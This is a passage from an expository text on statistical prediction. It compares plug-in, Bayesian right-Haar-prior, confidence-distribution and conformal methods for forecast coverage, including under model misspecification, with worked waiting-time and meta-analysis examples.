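### Bayesian prediction with a right Haar prior

A Bayesian predictive distribution always allows for parameter uncertainty, but its coverage depends on the prior. For some families, one prior makes the coverage exact.

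These are the homogeneous families described earlier. In the normal family, for instance, one particular change of origin and scale turns any given member into any other. A set of transformations with this property determines a prior called the *right Haar prior*. It is constant for a location parameter alone and 1/σ for a scale parameter σ, whether or not the location is also unknown. Adding a linear trend to the location leaves the prior unchanged. These priors do not integrate to 1, so nobody could hold them as beliefs, but they usually lead to proper posteriors.

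Severini and colleagues proved in *On an exact probability matching property of right-invariant priors* (2002) that certain Bayesian prediction regions based on right-invariant priors have frequentist coverage equal to their posterior probability. The result applies to the exponential, normal, lognormal, Gumbel, logistic, Cauchy and Weibull families, among others, and Jewson and colleagues use it to forecast extremes.

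The choice of prior matters even among priors that look neutral. Jeffreys's general rule gives the prior 1/σ² for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. With ten observations, the nominal 95 per cent Bayesian interval under that prior covers 93.6 per cent of outcomes, whatever the mean and variance. Under the right Haar prior, 1/σ, it covers exactly 95 per cent. The Jeffreys and right Haar priors are the same for the exponential distribution, which is why the Jeffreys prior worked well for the waiting times.

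The next table compares the methods on the ten waits.

| Method | 99% point, minutes | How often the next wait exceeds it, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| Average over simulated estimates | 25.8 | 1.6 |
| Shifted quantile | 28.3 | 1.1 |
| Pivot, calibration bootstrap, confidence distribution or right Haar prior | 29.2 | 1.0 |

The frequentist and Bayesian answers in the last row are the same distribution, not just the same 99% point. The two also agree for the normal family, where both give the t distribution. Frequentists and Bayesians still disagree about what the 1 per cent means, but a frequentist can use the Bayesian formula without believing the prior, and a Bayesian who adopts the prior also gets good long-run frequencies.

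In other location-scale families, such as the Gumbel, the calibration bootstrap and the right Haar prior both have exact coverage but can give different bounds from the same data, although the two are usually close. Tian and colleagues explain that the Bayesian bounds depend on the pattern of the observations around the fitted centre, while the bootstrap averages over all patterns. This favours the Bayesian bounds if one accepts Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox's advice about informative samples.

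Whether the methods are exact also depends on how the data were collected. The theorem of Tian and colleagues covers complete samples and studies that stop after a set number of failures, but not studies that stop on a set date, as most warranty records do. The methods are only approximate for those studies.

The Bayesian average has a closed formula for the exponential and normal families and their transformations, but rarely for other families. The usual alternative is to simulate from the posterior, which takes some skill to check. Jewson and colleagues instead used an expansion published in 2000, whose first term is the plug-in and whose second term corrects for parameter uncertainty. With 50 observations, they could not distinguish the resulting coverage from exact coverage for the logistic, Cauchy and Gumbel distributions, but it still fell slightly short for the Weibull and Fréchet.

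### When no such prior exists

The gamma, GEV and generalised Pareto families have no right Haar prior, because no change of units alters their shape parameter. Jewson and colleagues say that theory currently offers little help for these families and that trial and error is the only way to find a good method.

They tried three methods for the GEV. Averaging over the location and scale while keeping the shape at its maximum likelihood estimate still left a large error. The Jeffreys prior did worse than the plug-in. A prior of 1/σ on location and scale with a flat prior on the shape, which they used for their De Bilt forecast, worked best. Its coverage was nearly perfect with 100 observations, and with 50 it overcorrected slightly in their main test. With 25 it was less accurate but still better than the other methods.

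The forecaster therefore loses the guarantee, because a simulation can only show that a prior works at the shapes and sample sizes tried, and the real shape is unknown. A forecaster who has knowledge of the shape, perhaps from similar rivers or weather stations, may do better to include that knowledge in the prior. Jewson and colleagues accept that this could improve the forecasts, especially for parameters that are hard to estimate, but they did not test it.

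### Medical trials: what will the next study find?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of the same treatment. Besides the average effect, readers often want to know how large the effect might be in a new hospital or country. A prediction interval gives a range for that effect, but meta-analyses usually include few studies.

The standard model assumes that study k has its own true effect θₖ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The study reports an estimate of θₖ with a known error variance. The aim is to predict the true effect in the next study. A common interval, due to Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, is

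μ̂ ± t √(SE² + τ̂²)

where SE is the standard error of μ̂ and t is a quantile of the t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, for K studies. It allows for the error in the average effect but uses a single estimate of τ², the variance between studies. Five or six studies say very little about that variance.

*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) replaces the single estimate of τ² with a confidence distribution. It derives this distribution from Cochran's Q, a weighted sum of the squared differences between the study results and their average. Under the model, the exact distribution of Q is known for any value of τ². The confidence that τ² is at most v is the probability that Q would exceed its observed value if τ² equaled v.

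Each round of the simulation then draws a value of τ² from this distribution, a value of μ given that τ², and a new effect from the normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². After 5,000 rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the simulated effects form the prediction interval.

Noma and Schwarzer tested the method on simulated meta-analyses of 4 to 20 studies, with 5,000 repetitions for each setting. The conventional intervals had far too low coverage when there were few studies, especially with five studies and low to moderate variation between them. An earlier confidence-distribution method by Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa generally had coverage close to 95 per cent. The new method's coverage was as high or higher, sometimes a little above 95 per cent, and its intervals were slightly wider.

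They also applied the methods to two sets of six trials, one of intravenous iron for heart failure and one of vitamin K antagonists for preventing stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation. The effects are ratios, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

| Method | Iron, risk ratio | Vitamin K antagonists, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter | 0.58 to 1.14 | 0.24 to 0.59 |
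| Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa | 0.49 to 1.19 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| Noma and Schwarzer | 0.49 to 1.20 | 0.20 to 0.77 |

On the logarithmic scale, which the model uses, the new interval is 35 per cent wider than the conventional one for iron and 51 per cent wider for the stroke trials. The stroke trials show the problem with a single estimate most clearly. Their estimate of τ² is zero to three decimal places, so the conventional interval allows for no real variation between studies. Yet the 95 per cent confidence interval for τ² reaches 0.667. At that value, true effects would commonly differ from the average by a factor of up to five in either direction.

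Both conclusions hold with or without the correction. Every interval for iron includes 1, so a future study might find no benefit, and every interval for the stroke trials is entirely below 1. The correction does change how strong or weak an effect a hospital should be prepared for.

The steps for τ² and for μ given τ² are exact under the model, but Noma and Schwarzer do not claim exact coverage for the final interval, because combining exact steps does not guarantee it. Their simulations also drew the effects from the normal model that the method assumes. A vague Bayesian prior would not be a safe substitute either. They cite earlier work in which the coverage of Bayesian intervals in small meta-analyses depended on the prior and could be poor.

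### The case for the plug-in

All the corrections so far aim at coverage, and by other standards the plug-in can be the better method. The best-known example is Smith's comparison of squared errors for the exponential. Suppose somebody fixes a level in advance, and the true probability of exceeding it is p. With L = ln(1/p), the mean squared error of an estimate of p is, for large n, about

(p²L²/n) (1 + q/n)

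where q is 5 − 7L + 1.75L² for the plug-in and 5 − 10L + 3.5L² for the Bayesian estimate with the Jeffreys prior. The Bayesian q is smaller only if L is below 12/7, which gives the threshold of 0.18 mentioned earlier, below which the plug-in is more accurate.

The difference matters in small samples. For a level that waits exceed 1 per cent of the time, the plug-in estimate of that probability averages 1.5 per cent over repeated samples of ten waits, with a root-mean-square error of 1.9 percentage points. The Bayesian estimate averages 2.7 per cent, with an error of 3.0 points, even though the 99% point of the same Bayesian distribution has exactly the right coverage.

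The two results are compatible because, as with the bias at fixed thresholds, samples of unusually long waits cause most of the squared error in the estimated probability, while samples of unusually short waits cause most of the shortfall in coverage. The Bayesian method raises both the estimated probability and the 99% point in every sample, so it improves the coverage but worsens the squared error.

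For the same reason, unbiased estimates of tail probabilities are not calibrated. For the exponential, an unbiased estimate of the chance of exceeding a fixed level z is (1 − z/S)^(n−1), or zero if z is greater than S. Its average over repeated samples equals the true chance for every z. For the ten waits it puts the 99% point at 20.0 minutes, even lower than the plug-in does, and the next wait exceeds a point computed this way 3.4 per cent of the time. It also gives a wait of more than 50 minutes zero probability. Conversely, Jewson and colleagues found in simulations that the well-calibrated Bayesian return levels were too high on average, and more biased than the maximum likelihood ones. They conclude that low bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable forecasts.

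Smith also looked for a Bayesian estimate that would do better than the plug-in in the tail. He chose the estimate that minimises the squared error divided by pʳ. Setting r = 0 gives the ordinary posterior mean, which is best for coverage. Far into the tail, r = 2 is best for squared error and r = 1 is best for the logarithmic penalty. He showed that the same values are optimal for many other families.

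Based on the ten waits, the probability of a wait of more than 23.0 minutes is 2.3 per cent with the ordinary Bayesian method, 1 per cent with the plug-in, and about one in 220 million with the r = 2 estimate. That last figure is far too low to plan on after ten observations. It is so low because squared error hardly penalises underestimating the probability of a rare event. For the same reason, the plug-in's better performance under squared error is weaker evidence in its favour.

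Smith also scored the estimates on whether the outcome exceeded the fixed level, using a harsher, logarithmic penalty, and here the plug-in was sometimes best. With 500 observations, the ordinary Bayesian estimate was best for true probabilities down to about 2 per cent, the plug-in from there down to about six in a million, and the r = 1 estimate below that. This is consistent with Aitchison's result, which concerns the log score of the whole distribution. An average over all outcomes can favour the Bayesian distribution even if the plug-in is better for one rare event.

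Smith wrote that the plug-in's occasional superiority is "not seen as an argument in favour of that approach", but as a warning against assuming that Bayesian estimates must be better. That view seems right for reserves and flood walls, but the case for the plug-in is stronger when the level is fixed. An insurer pricing many contracts, each of which pays out above a level written into it, needs the estimated probabilities to be right on average. In the waiting-time example, the insurer would charge 2.7 times the expected payout if it used the calibrated estimate, and 1.5 times if it used the plug-in.

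A Bayesian would object that this average holds the true mean fixed, while the insurer knows only the data. The objection is sound if the insurer's prior describes how the true means vary from contract to contract, and the posterior mean is then the fair price. But a right Haar prior is chosen for its coverage, which gives no reason to expect that it describes this variation.

### Shalizi's three responses

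In *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, Shalizi considers what a frequentist should do about the randomness that the plug-in leaves out, and lists three responses.

One option is to keep using plug-in distributions. He doubts that the extra spread of the Bayesian distribution in small samples is "getting anything right". He suggests thinking of the Bayesian distribution as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, and a forecaster might prefer the opposite.

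When the family is right, the extra spread gets the coverage right. The trade-off he describes also does not hold in the tail of the waiting-time example. For the level with a true exceedance probability of 1 per cent, the Bayesian estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points and the plug-in 1.9, so the Bayesian estimate has more variance as well as more bias. But his doubt is reasonable for someone who does not need coverage, or who does not trust the family enough to care about corrections that depend on it.

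Another response is to control the *regret*, which is how much worse the forecast does than the best member of the family in hindsight. Shalizi notes that this can be a tractable optimisation problem but does not work one out. The waiting times give a simple example. For each possible next wait, we calculate the highest likelihood that any exponential distribution gives to all eleven waits together, then rescale these values to integrate to 1 and use them as the predictive density. The regret is then the same whatever the next wait is. The resulting chance of a wait longer than y minutes is (1 + y/50)^(−10), which matches the exact pivot even though the calculation does not use coverage.

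His remaining response is to "project confidence", which means building prediction sets at every confidence level and reading them as a distribution. Lawless and Fredette's method does this within a model family, but conformal prediction, covered in the next section, can do it without one.

### Choosing by purpose

These methods disagree most when data are scarce and the event is rare. The choice then depends on what the forecast is for. The next table lists the main cases.

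| Purpose | What has to be right | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a reserve or a wall height from the data | Coverage | Pivot or right Haar prior; otherwise calibration bootstrap |
| Estimating the chance of passing a level fixed in advance | Bias or squared error of that probability | Plug-in or unbiased estimate |
| Issuing whole distributions for others to score | Average log score | Bayesian average |
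| Making one decision with real prior knowledge | Expected loss given that knowledge | Bayesian average with that prior |
| Publishing a simple formula from a large sample | Ease of use | Plug-in, with its coverage checked by simulation |

When a forecaster does not know how others will use the forecast, a calibrated distribution is probably the safer default, because people usually expect outcomes to exceed a 1 per cent level 1 per cent of the time. If they also need an expected cost, the forecaster should report it separately, since a distribution with good quantiles may have a misleading or infinite mean.

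It helps to simulate the plug-in's coverage for the family, sample size and probability in question before choosing an elaborate correction. With 110 waits, the next wait exceeds the fitted 99% point about 1.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, a difference that would change few decisions. With ten waits, the correction adds more than six minutes to that point, and for an exponential forecast it takes one line of arithmetic.

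## When the true process is outside the model family

The corrections in the previous section all assume that some member of the family is true. If none is, the family is *misspecified*. More data still remove the uncertainty about the parameters, but the forecast converges to the wrong distribution. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows.

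### What the estimate converges to

Maximum likelihood selects the member with the lowest average log score on the data. Write g for the true density and f_θ for a member of the family. As the sample grows, the average log score of f_θ approaches its expected value under g, which splits into two parts:

E[−ln f_θ(Y)] = E[−ln g(Y)] + D(g, f_θ)

The first term on the right does not depend on θ, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The member with the lowest expected score is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from the truth.

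White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, extended work by Huber and Berk by showing that the estimate converges to this closest member under fairly general conditions. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the closest member's parameter value *pseudo-true* and stresses that fitting targets this value, whatever the modeller wanted to estimate. White warned that the limit may not be right for a particular quantity of interest.

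The normal family shows how some quantities can be right and others wrong. If the true process has mean μ and variance σ², a normal distribution with mean m and variance v has the expected log score

½ ln(2πv) + [σ² + (μ − m)²] / (2v)

This is lowest at m = μ and v = σ². With enough data, a fitted normal distribution therefore has the right mean and variance even if outcomes are far from normal. Its quantiles can still be wrong. If the modeller fixes v in advance, its variance can be wrong too.

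### A variance fixed too low

Suppose a forecaster assumes a measurement has variance 1, perhaps from an instrument's data sheet, and estimates only the mean. The measurements are normal with standard deviation 2. With unlimited data, the estimated mean equals the true mean μ, and the nominal 95 per cent interval is μ ± 1.96. This extends only 0.98 true standard deviations either side of the mean, so it contains 67.3 per cent of outcomes.

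With ten observations, the plug-in interval covers 65.0 per cent. Allowing for the uncertainty in the mean widens the interval by a factor of √1.1 and raises the coverage to 67.3 per cent. This correction recovers a little over two of the 30 points by which the plug-in interval falls short. The corrected interval has the same coverage at every sample size, because both its width and the standard deviation of the prediction error are proportional to √(1 + 1/n).

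If the true standard deviation were one half, the same nominal 95 per cent interval would contain 99.99 per cent of outcomes. A wrong family can therefore make a forecast much too wide as well as much too narrow.

### A normal distribution fitted to Laplace data

In many problems the forecaster estimates the variance too, and only the shape of the family is wrong. Suppose the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. With a scale of 1, the probability of an outcome more than k units from the centre is e^(−k), and the variance is 2. A normal distribution fitted to unlimited data from this distribution has the right centre and variance. The next table shows the share of outcomes that fall within the fitted normal's central intervals.

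| Nominal coverage, per cent | Actual coverage, per cent |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61.5 |
| 80 | 83.7 |
| 90 | 90.2 |
| 95 | 93.7 |
| 99 | 97.4 |
| 99.9 | 99.0 |

The same forecast is too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tails, but its 90 per cent interval is almost exactly right, so checking only that interval would not reveal the problem. The fitted distribution gives a 0.47 per cent chance of an outcome more than 4 units from the centre. The true chance is 1.83 per cent, about four times as high. Beyond 6 units, the fitted chance is about one in 45,000 and the true chance is one in 400, so the forecast understates the risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

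The fit is still good by the standard that maximum likelihood uses. Its divergence from the truth is only 0.07 per forecast, compared with 0.81 in the fixed-variance example, because errors in the far tail barely affect an average score.

Fitting a Laplace distribution to normal data reverses the errors. The nominal 50 per cent interval covers 42 per cent of outcomes, and the nominal 95 per cent interval covers 98 per cent. The forecast overstates the chance of an outcome more than four standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 105. Whether misspecification makes a forecast overconfident therefore depends on the model family, the true process and the event.

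Misspecification also makes the choice of estimator matter in the limit, because estimators that would converge to the same member of a correct family can converge to different members of a wrong one. Fitting the normal to the Laplace data by maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 1.41, while matching the quartiles gives 1.03. Matching the quartiles makes the 50 per cent interval exactly right, but the 95 per cent interval then covers only 87 per cent. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) defends maximum likelihood as a reasonable default because its limit minimises the divergence, though this defence is weaker when a forecaster needs one particular quantile to be right.

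### Averaging over the family does not help in the limit

A Bayesian predictive distribution need not belong to the family, so averaging can bring it closer to the truth in small samples. But as data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the member closest to the truth, and the average approaches a plug-in forecast from that member. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this result, which covers families that cannot be described with finitely many parameters.

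*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) illustrates the effect by fitting a straight line to data from a sine curve. As the sample grows from 15 to 50 to 250 observations, the posterior tightens around a line that cannot fit the curve. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe the same problem in medicine. If the regression equation omits something that matters, the posterior for a patient's risk narrows around the risk implied by the best available equation, which may differ from the true risk.

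Averaging can leave the forecast too narrow in some places but not in others. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) reconstructs the speed of seismic waves underground using a model that has the wrong sensor positions. The Bayesian posterior is overconfident near the sensors, but in the central region it is wider than an alternative designed for wrong models.

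The concentration result has exceptions. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior need not converge. The simplest case is a tie for the member closest to the truth. Suppose the family contains only two normal distributions, with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, and the truth is a normal with mean 0 and variance 1. With equal prior odds, the logarithm of the posterior odds is twice the sum of the observations, which wanders without settling. After a hundred observations, there is an 82 per cent chance that the posterior puts more than 99 per cent of its weight on one of the two members, although neither is closer to the truth.

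*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reports simulations with non-convex families, in which a mixture of members can lie outside the family. In these simulations, the posterior settles on the best mixture of members instead of the closest single member. This does not happen for every non-convex family. For example, the family of normal distributions with variance 1 is not convex, but with a flat prior the posterior for the mean is a normal distribution centered on the sample mean with variance 1/n, which shrinks to a point as n grows, whatever the true distribution is.

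### Uncertainty about the parameter can be wrong too

In the fixed-variance example, the posterior for μ is also too narrow. Its variance is 1/n, but the sample mean varies around μ with variance 4/n, so a 95 per cent posterior interval contains μ only 67 per cent of the time.

A standard frequentist correction is the *sandwich estimator*, which Geyer (2003) derives step by step in *5601 Notes*. Let J be the expected curvature of the log-likelihood for one observation, evaluated at the family member closest to the true process, and let V be the variance of its slope there. In large samples the estimate has variance V/(nJ²). This reduces to 1/(nJ) when the family contains the true process, because J and V are then equal, but otherwise they can differ. Here J is 1 and V is 4, so the formula gives the correct variance, 4/n.

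This makes the confidence interval for the mean valid but does little to improve the forecast. With ten observations, a prediction interval based on variance 1 + 4/10 covers 73 per cent of outcomes. As the sample grows, the extra term shrinks towards zero and coverage falls back to 67 per cent.

The same problem arises in *predictive Bayesian inference*, which uses neither a prior nor a likelihood. The analyst supplies only a rule for predicting the next observation from the previous ones. A computer uses the rule to simulate a long continuation of the data and calculates the quantity of interest, such as the mean, from the real and simulated values together. Repeating this many times gives a distribution that the analyst treats as a posterior.

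Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that the spread of this distribution comes entirely from the prediction rule. For the mean, the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval in large samples is

2Φ(1.96 √r) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and r is the variance of the rule's predictions in the limit, divided by the true variance of the data. If r is one quarter, this is again 67 per cent.

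The simulations used 500 data sets at each of three sample sizes, from 100 to 500. When the rule used the right variance, the intervals covered the true mean 92 to 95.5 per cent of the time. Coverage fell to between 70.5 and 74.5 per cent when the rule used half the estimated variance, and rose to 100 per cent when it used double. The formula with r = ½ gives 83 per cent, so halving the variance reduced coverage more than the formula seems to imply. This is probably because the rule re-estimates the variance from its own simulated values, which makes the shortfall grow. If the halving applies at every step, the final mean has only a third of the variance it should have, which implies coverage of 74 per cent.

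The results were almost the same when the data came from a skewed gamma distribution but the rule still predicted normal values. For inference about a mean, the wrong shape did no harm as long as the variance was right. But it can distort a forecast of the next outcome even when the variance is right, as the Laplace example shows.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose to keep the averaging but choose the weights for a different purpose. Let Q be any distribution of weights over the parameters and Π the prior. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

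−(1/n) Σ ∫ ln p(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, Π)/n

The first term is the average log score of the members, weighted by Q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it fades as n grows. Putting all the weight on the best single member gives the lowest average score, so the posterior collapses onto that member.

The *predictively oriented posterior* (PRO posterior) minimises almost the same expression:

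−(1/n) Σ ln ∫ p(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, Π)/n

Only the order of the logarithm and the integral has changed, so the first term is now the log score of the averaged forecast instead of the average log score of the separate forecasts. A mixture can score better than any of its members, so Q need not concentrate on one member. In the limit, Q gives the mixture closest to the truth. If the family contains the true process, that mixture is the single true member, and the PRO posterior concentrates on it as the ordinary posterior does. The general version replaces the log score with any proper scoring rule.

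In the tie between two normal distributions, the best Q gives each member half the weight. This reduces the divergence from the truth to about 0.13, compared with 0.5 for either member alone. When the variance is fixed at 1 but the true standard deviation is 2, a mixture can match the truth exactly. Mixing normal distributions of variance 1 whose means follow a normal distribution with variance 3 gives a normal distribution with the true variance of 4, so the nominal 95 per cent interval covers 95 per cent. The Laplace distribution is also a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so in the limit the method can recover it from the normal family.

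Mixing members of the family does not help when every member is too wide. If the true standard deviation is one half, any mixture of normals with variance 1 has a variance of at least 1. The best mixture is the single normal centred on μ, and its 95 per cent interval still covers 99.99 per cent of outcomes.

McLatchie and colleagues argue that the weights represent a kind of uncertainty that scientists care about. Measurements of how fast the universe is expanding contradict the standard cosmological model. Collecting more of the same measurements would not make a cosmologist surer of that model's predictions, but an ordinary posterior would keep narrowing. However, the PRO weights no longer describe beliefs about a fixed quantity, so they are unsuitable for estimating the mean. In the example with variance 4, they give the mean a standard deviation of 1.7 however much data there is, even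 though a large sample determines the true mean almost exactly.

The method lacks two conveniences of Bayes's rule. It has no simple way to update the weights when a new observation arrives, so the forecaster has to redo the optimisation with all the data. The weights also have no explicit density, even in simple models, so standard simulation methods do not apply directly. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by approximating Q with m jointly simulated parameter values, which adds an error of order 1/m. In the paper's bound, the error from having only n observations shrinks no faster than ln n/√n, which is slow, although actual performance may be better.

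The 2025 paper also states that PRO forecasts dominate Bayesian ones in finite samples. This cannot always be true, because by Aitchison's theorem the Bayesian forecast has the best average log score when both the family and the prior are right. The argument for PRO posteriors is therefore strongest when the forecaster has good reason to think the family is wrong and enough data that parameter uncertainty is the smaller problem.

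### Forecasting one outcome after another

Many forecasters predict repeatedly, refitting the model after each outcome. Researchers in data compression study this case because the total log score equals the length of the message needed to encode the outcomes. They compare the forecaster's total with the total for the family member closest to the true process, and study how fast the excess grows.

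For a one-parameter family that contains the truth, both the plug-in and the Bayesian forecasts have an expected excess of about ½ ln n after n outcomes. When the family is wrong, the Bayesian excess typically stays at ½ ln n. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, report that the plug-in excess becomes

½ (true variance / variance of the closest member) ln n

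In the fixed-variance example, the ratio is 4. After i observations, the estimated mean has an average squared error of 4/i, and the expected excess for the next forecast is half of that, 2/i. Over a thousand outcomes, leaving out the first because there is nothing to predict it from, the plug-in excess adds up to 15.0. The flat-prior Bayesian forecast has variance 1 + 1/i instead of 1, and its total excess is 3.5, whatever the true variance is.

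Grünwald and Kotłowski prove that no other estimator avoids the problem in general. For almost all true means, any estimator's errors are at least about as large as those of the sample mean, and the variance of the family member closest to the true process determines how much each error adds to the loss. To guarantee an excess loss of ½ ln n, the forecaster must use a predictive distribution outside the family. The problem does not arise for independent yes-or-no outcomes, because the family cannot be wrong for them.

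They offer a simple repair. If the fitted density has mean m and standard deviation s after n observations, multiply it at each outcome y by

[1 + ((y − m)/s)² / (2n)] / [1 + 1/(2n)]

This "slightly squashed" density is lower than the fitted one within one standard deviation of the mean and higher beyond that. After ten observations, it is 5 per cent lower at the mean and 38 per cent higher at three standard deviations. Under mild conditions, the squashed density brings the excess back to about ½ ln n, and it is as easy to compute as the plug-in. *Following the Flattened Leader* (Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij) extends the idea to families with several parameters.

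The excess is measured against the closest member of the family, which is worse than the true distribution by 0.81 per forecast, or about 806 over the thousand outcomes. By comparison, the squashed and Bayesian forecasts reduce the loss by only 11 or 12 points. If the true variance is smaller than the family's, the ratio is below 1 and the plug-in does better than the Bayesian forecast.

The excess matters more when someone uses the totals to choose between families. Kotłowski and colleagues tested this with counts from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. At a mean of 8, the Poisson variance is 8 and the geometric variance is 72, so the Poisson plug-in forecasts have nine times the usual excess on geometric data, while the geometric forecasts have only a ninth of it on Poisson data. Both effects favour the geometric family, and in the simulations the plug-in criterion's bias towards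 it grew with the sample size, whichever family was true. Squashing greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the Bayesian criterion was somewhat more reliable.

### Choosing the family after seeing the data

Forecasters often try several families on the data, keep the one that fits best and then calculate the forecast as if they had considered no others. Chris Chatfield's *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* and David Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, both published in 1995, made this problem a central topic in statistics. Chatfield argued that using the same data to choose a model and to fit it makes the model look better than it is, so the intervals are too narrow.

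Suppose a forecaster has 20 observations of an outcome and 20 candidate predictors, all unrelated to it. The best-fitting predictor will typically appear to explain about 23 per cent of the variation. The usual 95 per cent prediction interval from a regression on that predictor covers roughly 90 per cent of new outcomes. The interval allows for parameter uncertainty, and it would cover exactly 95 per cent if the forecaster had chosen the predictor in advance. Coverage falls because picking the best fit makes the residuals look too small and shifts the centre of the forecast in response to an irrelevant variable.

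Draper recommended averaging over several plausible models instead of choosing one. If model k has weight w_k and predicts with mean m_k and variance v_k, the variance of the averaged forecast is

Σ w_k v_k + Σ w_k (m_k − m̄)²

where m̄ is the weighted average of the means. The first term is the uncertainty within the models. The second is the disagreement between them, which a forecaster who keeps only one model leaves out.

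For the De Bilt heatwave, the three preferred models gave return periods of 34, 44 and 52 years. Averaging their probabilities, with the AIC weights rescaled to sum to one, gives 43 years. This is close to the return period from the model with the highest weight, but reporting that model alone would hide how much the three disagree.

Model averaging accounts only for uncertainty among the listed models. If none of them is true, more data will usually shift the weight towards the listed model closest to the truth, just as it shifts a parameter estimate towards the closest member of a single family. Modellers also tend to list similar models, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right.

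### Recalibrating on data the model has not seen

A forecaster can also keep the model family and correct its intervals using outcomes not used in fitting. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with a regression that omits a relevant variable. They fitted the model's 20 coefficients to 30 observations, used another 30 to find how far into the tails a 90 per cent interval had to reach, and tested the result on 300 more.

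The model assumed an error variance of 4, which would have been correct if it had included the missing variable. If that variable is standard normal, like the others, a coefficient of 1 raises the real error variance to 5 and a coefficient of 3 raises it to 13. Even with unlimited data to fit the other coefficients, the nominal 90 per cent interval would cover 86 per cent of outcomes in the first case and 64 per cent in the second.

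When the missing variable's coefficient was 1 in the simulations, the uncorrected intervals fell short of 90 per cent coverage and the recalibrated ones reached it, unless the prior was far from the true coefficients. With a coefficient of 3, recalibration helped but neither set of intervals reached the target. Melev and Kauermann attribute this to numerical problems, because the model gave some real outcomes probabilities too small for their simulation to represent. The uncorrected intervals also fell short in a separate test with no missing variable, so the omission does not explain the whole shortfall. Each result is an average over only ten simulated data sets.

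### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns recalibration into an exact guarantee. In its simplest form, for an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α, the steps are:

1. Fit any model to one part of the data.
2. For each of the m observations in the other part, record the distance between the outcome and the model's prediction.
3. Let k be (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and find the k-th smallest distance.
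4. Predict that the next outcome will lie within that distance of the model's prediction.

The guarantee requires the m observations and the next case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one process satisfy this. If there are no ties, the next distance is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 distances, so it is one of the k smallest with probability k/(m + 1). This argument doesn't depend on the model's form, so it holds even if the model is badly wrong.

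With 99 observations set aside, a 95 per cent interval uses the 95th smallest distance and covers the next outcome exactly 95 per cent of the time, both for the normal data with the wrong variance and for the Laplace data. Adding 1 to m matters in small samples. With 30 held-out outcomes, Melev and Kauermann's rule requires a 90 per cent interval to contain 27 of them, which guarantees coverage of only 27/31, or 87 per cent. The conformal rule uses the 28th smallest distance and guarantees 28/31, or 90.3 per cent. Measuring distance in the units of the outcome also avoids Melev and Kauermann's numerical problem.

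A better model still helps, because it produces smaller distances and hence narrower intervals. The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over repeated draws of the held-out data and the next outcome. For a particular set of 99 held-out observations, the intervals will typically cover between 93 and 97 per cent of all future outcomes.

The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of case separately. Suppose nine patients in ten are easy to predict, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and the rest are hard to predict, with normal errors of standard deviation 3. A fixed-width interval that covers 95 per cent of all patients extends about 2.5 units either side of the prediction. It covers 98.9 per cent of the easy patients but only 60 per cent of the hard ones. A doctor who knows that a patient belongs to the hard group should not rely on the 95 per cent figure for that patient.

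The forecaster can recalibrate within each group, which needs enough data from every group, or divide each distance by an estimate of how hard the case is to predict, which works only as well as the estimate. Neither approach extends the guarantee to every individual. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, when cases differ on a continuous characteristic, any method that guarantees coverage at every value of that characteristic without further assumptions must give intervals of infinite expected length.

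Exchangeability can also fail. In a warming climate, next year's maximum temperature does not come from the same distribution as those of a century ago. Missing data cause a similar problem if whether an outcome is missing depends on its value. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) treats a problem of this sort by estimating an extra function from the data. For the simplest version of its method, coverage is at least the nominal level minus a bound on the average error in that estimate, so the guarantee again depends partly on how accurate an estimate is.

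### Hill's rank rule

Applying the same reasoning to the outcomes themselves, at every confidence level, gives a predictive distribution without a model, which is one way to carry out Shalizi's suggestion of projecting confidence. The n past observations divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and the next observation falls in each gap with probability 1/(n + 1). Bruce Hill proposed this rule in 1968, and *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) builds on it.

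After ten waiting times, the next wait has a 9.1 per cent chance of falling in each of the eleven gaps. The rule does not specify how that probability is spread within a gap, so it can give only bounds for most events. If the longest of the ten waits was 14 minutes, the chance that the next exceeds 23 minutes is between 0 and 9.1 per cent. The exponential plug-in gives 1 per cent and the exact correction gives 2.3 per cent. Both lie within the bounds, and the ten waits alone cannot show which is better.

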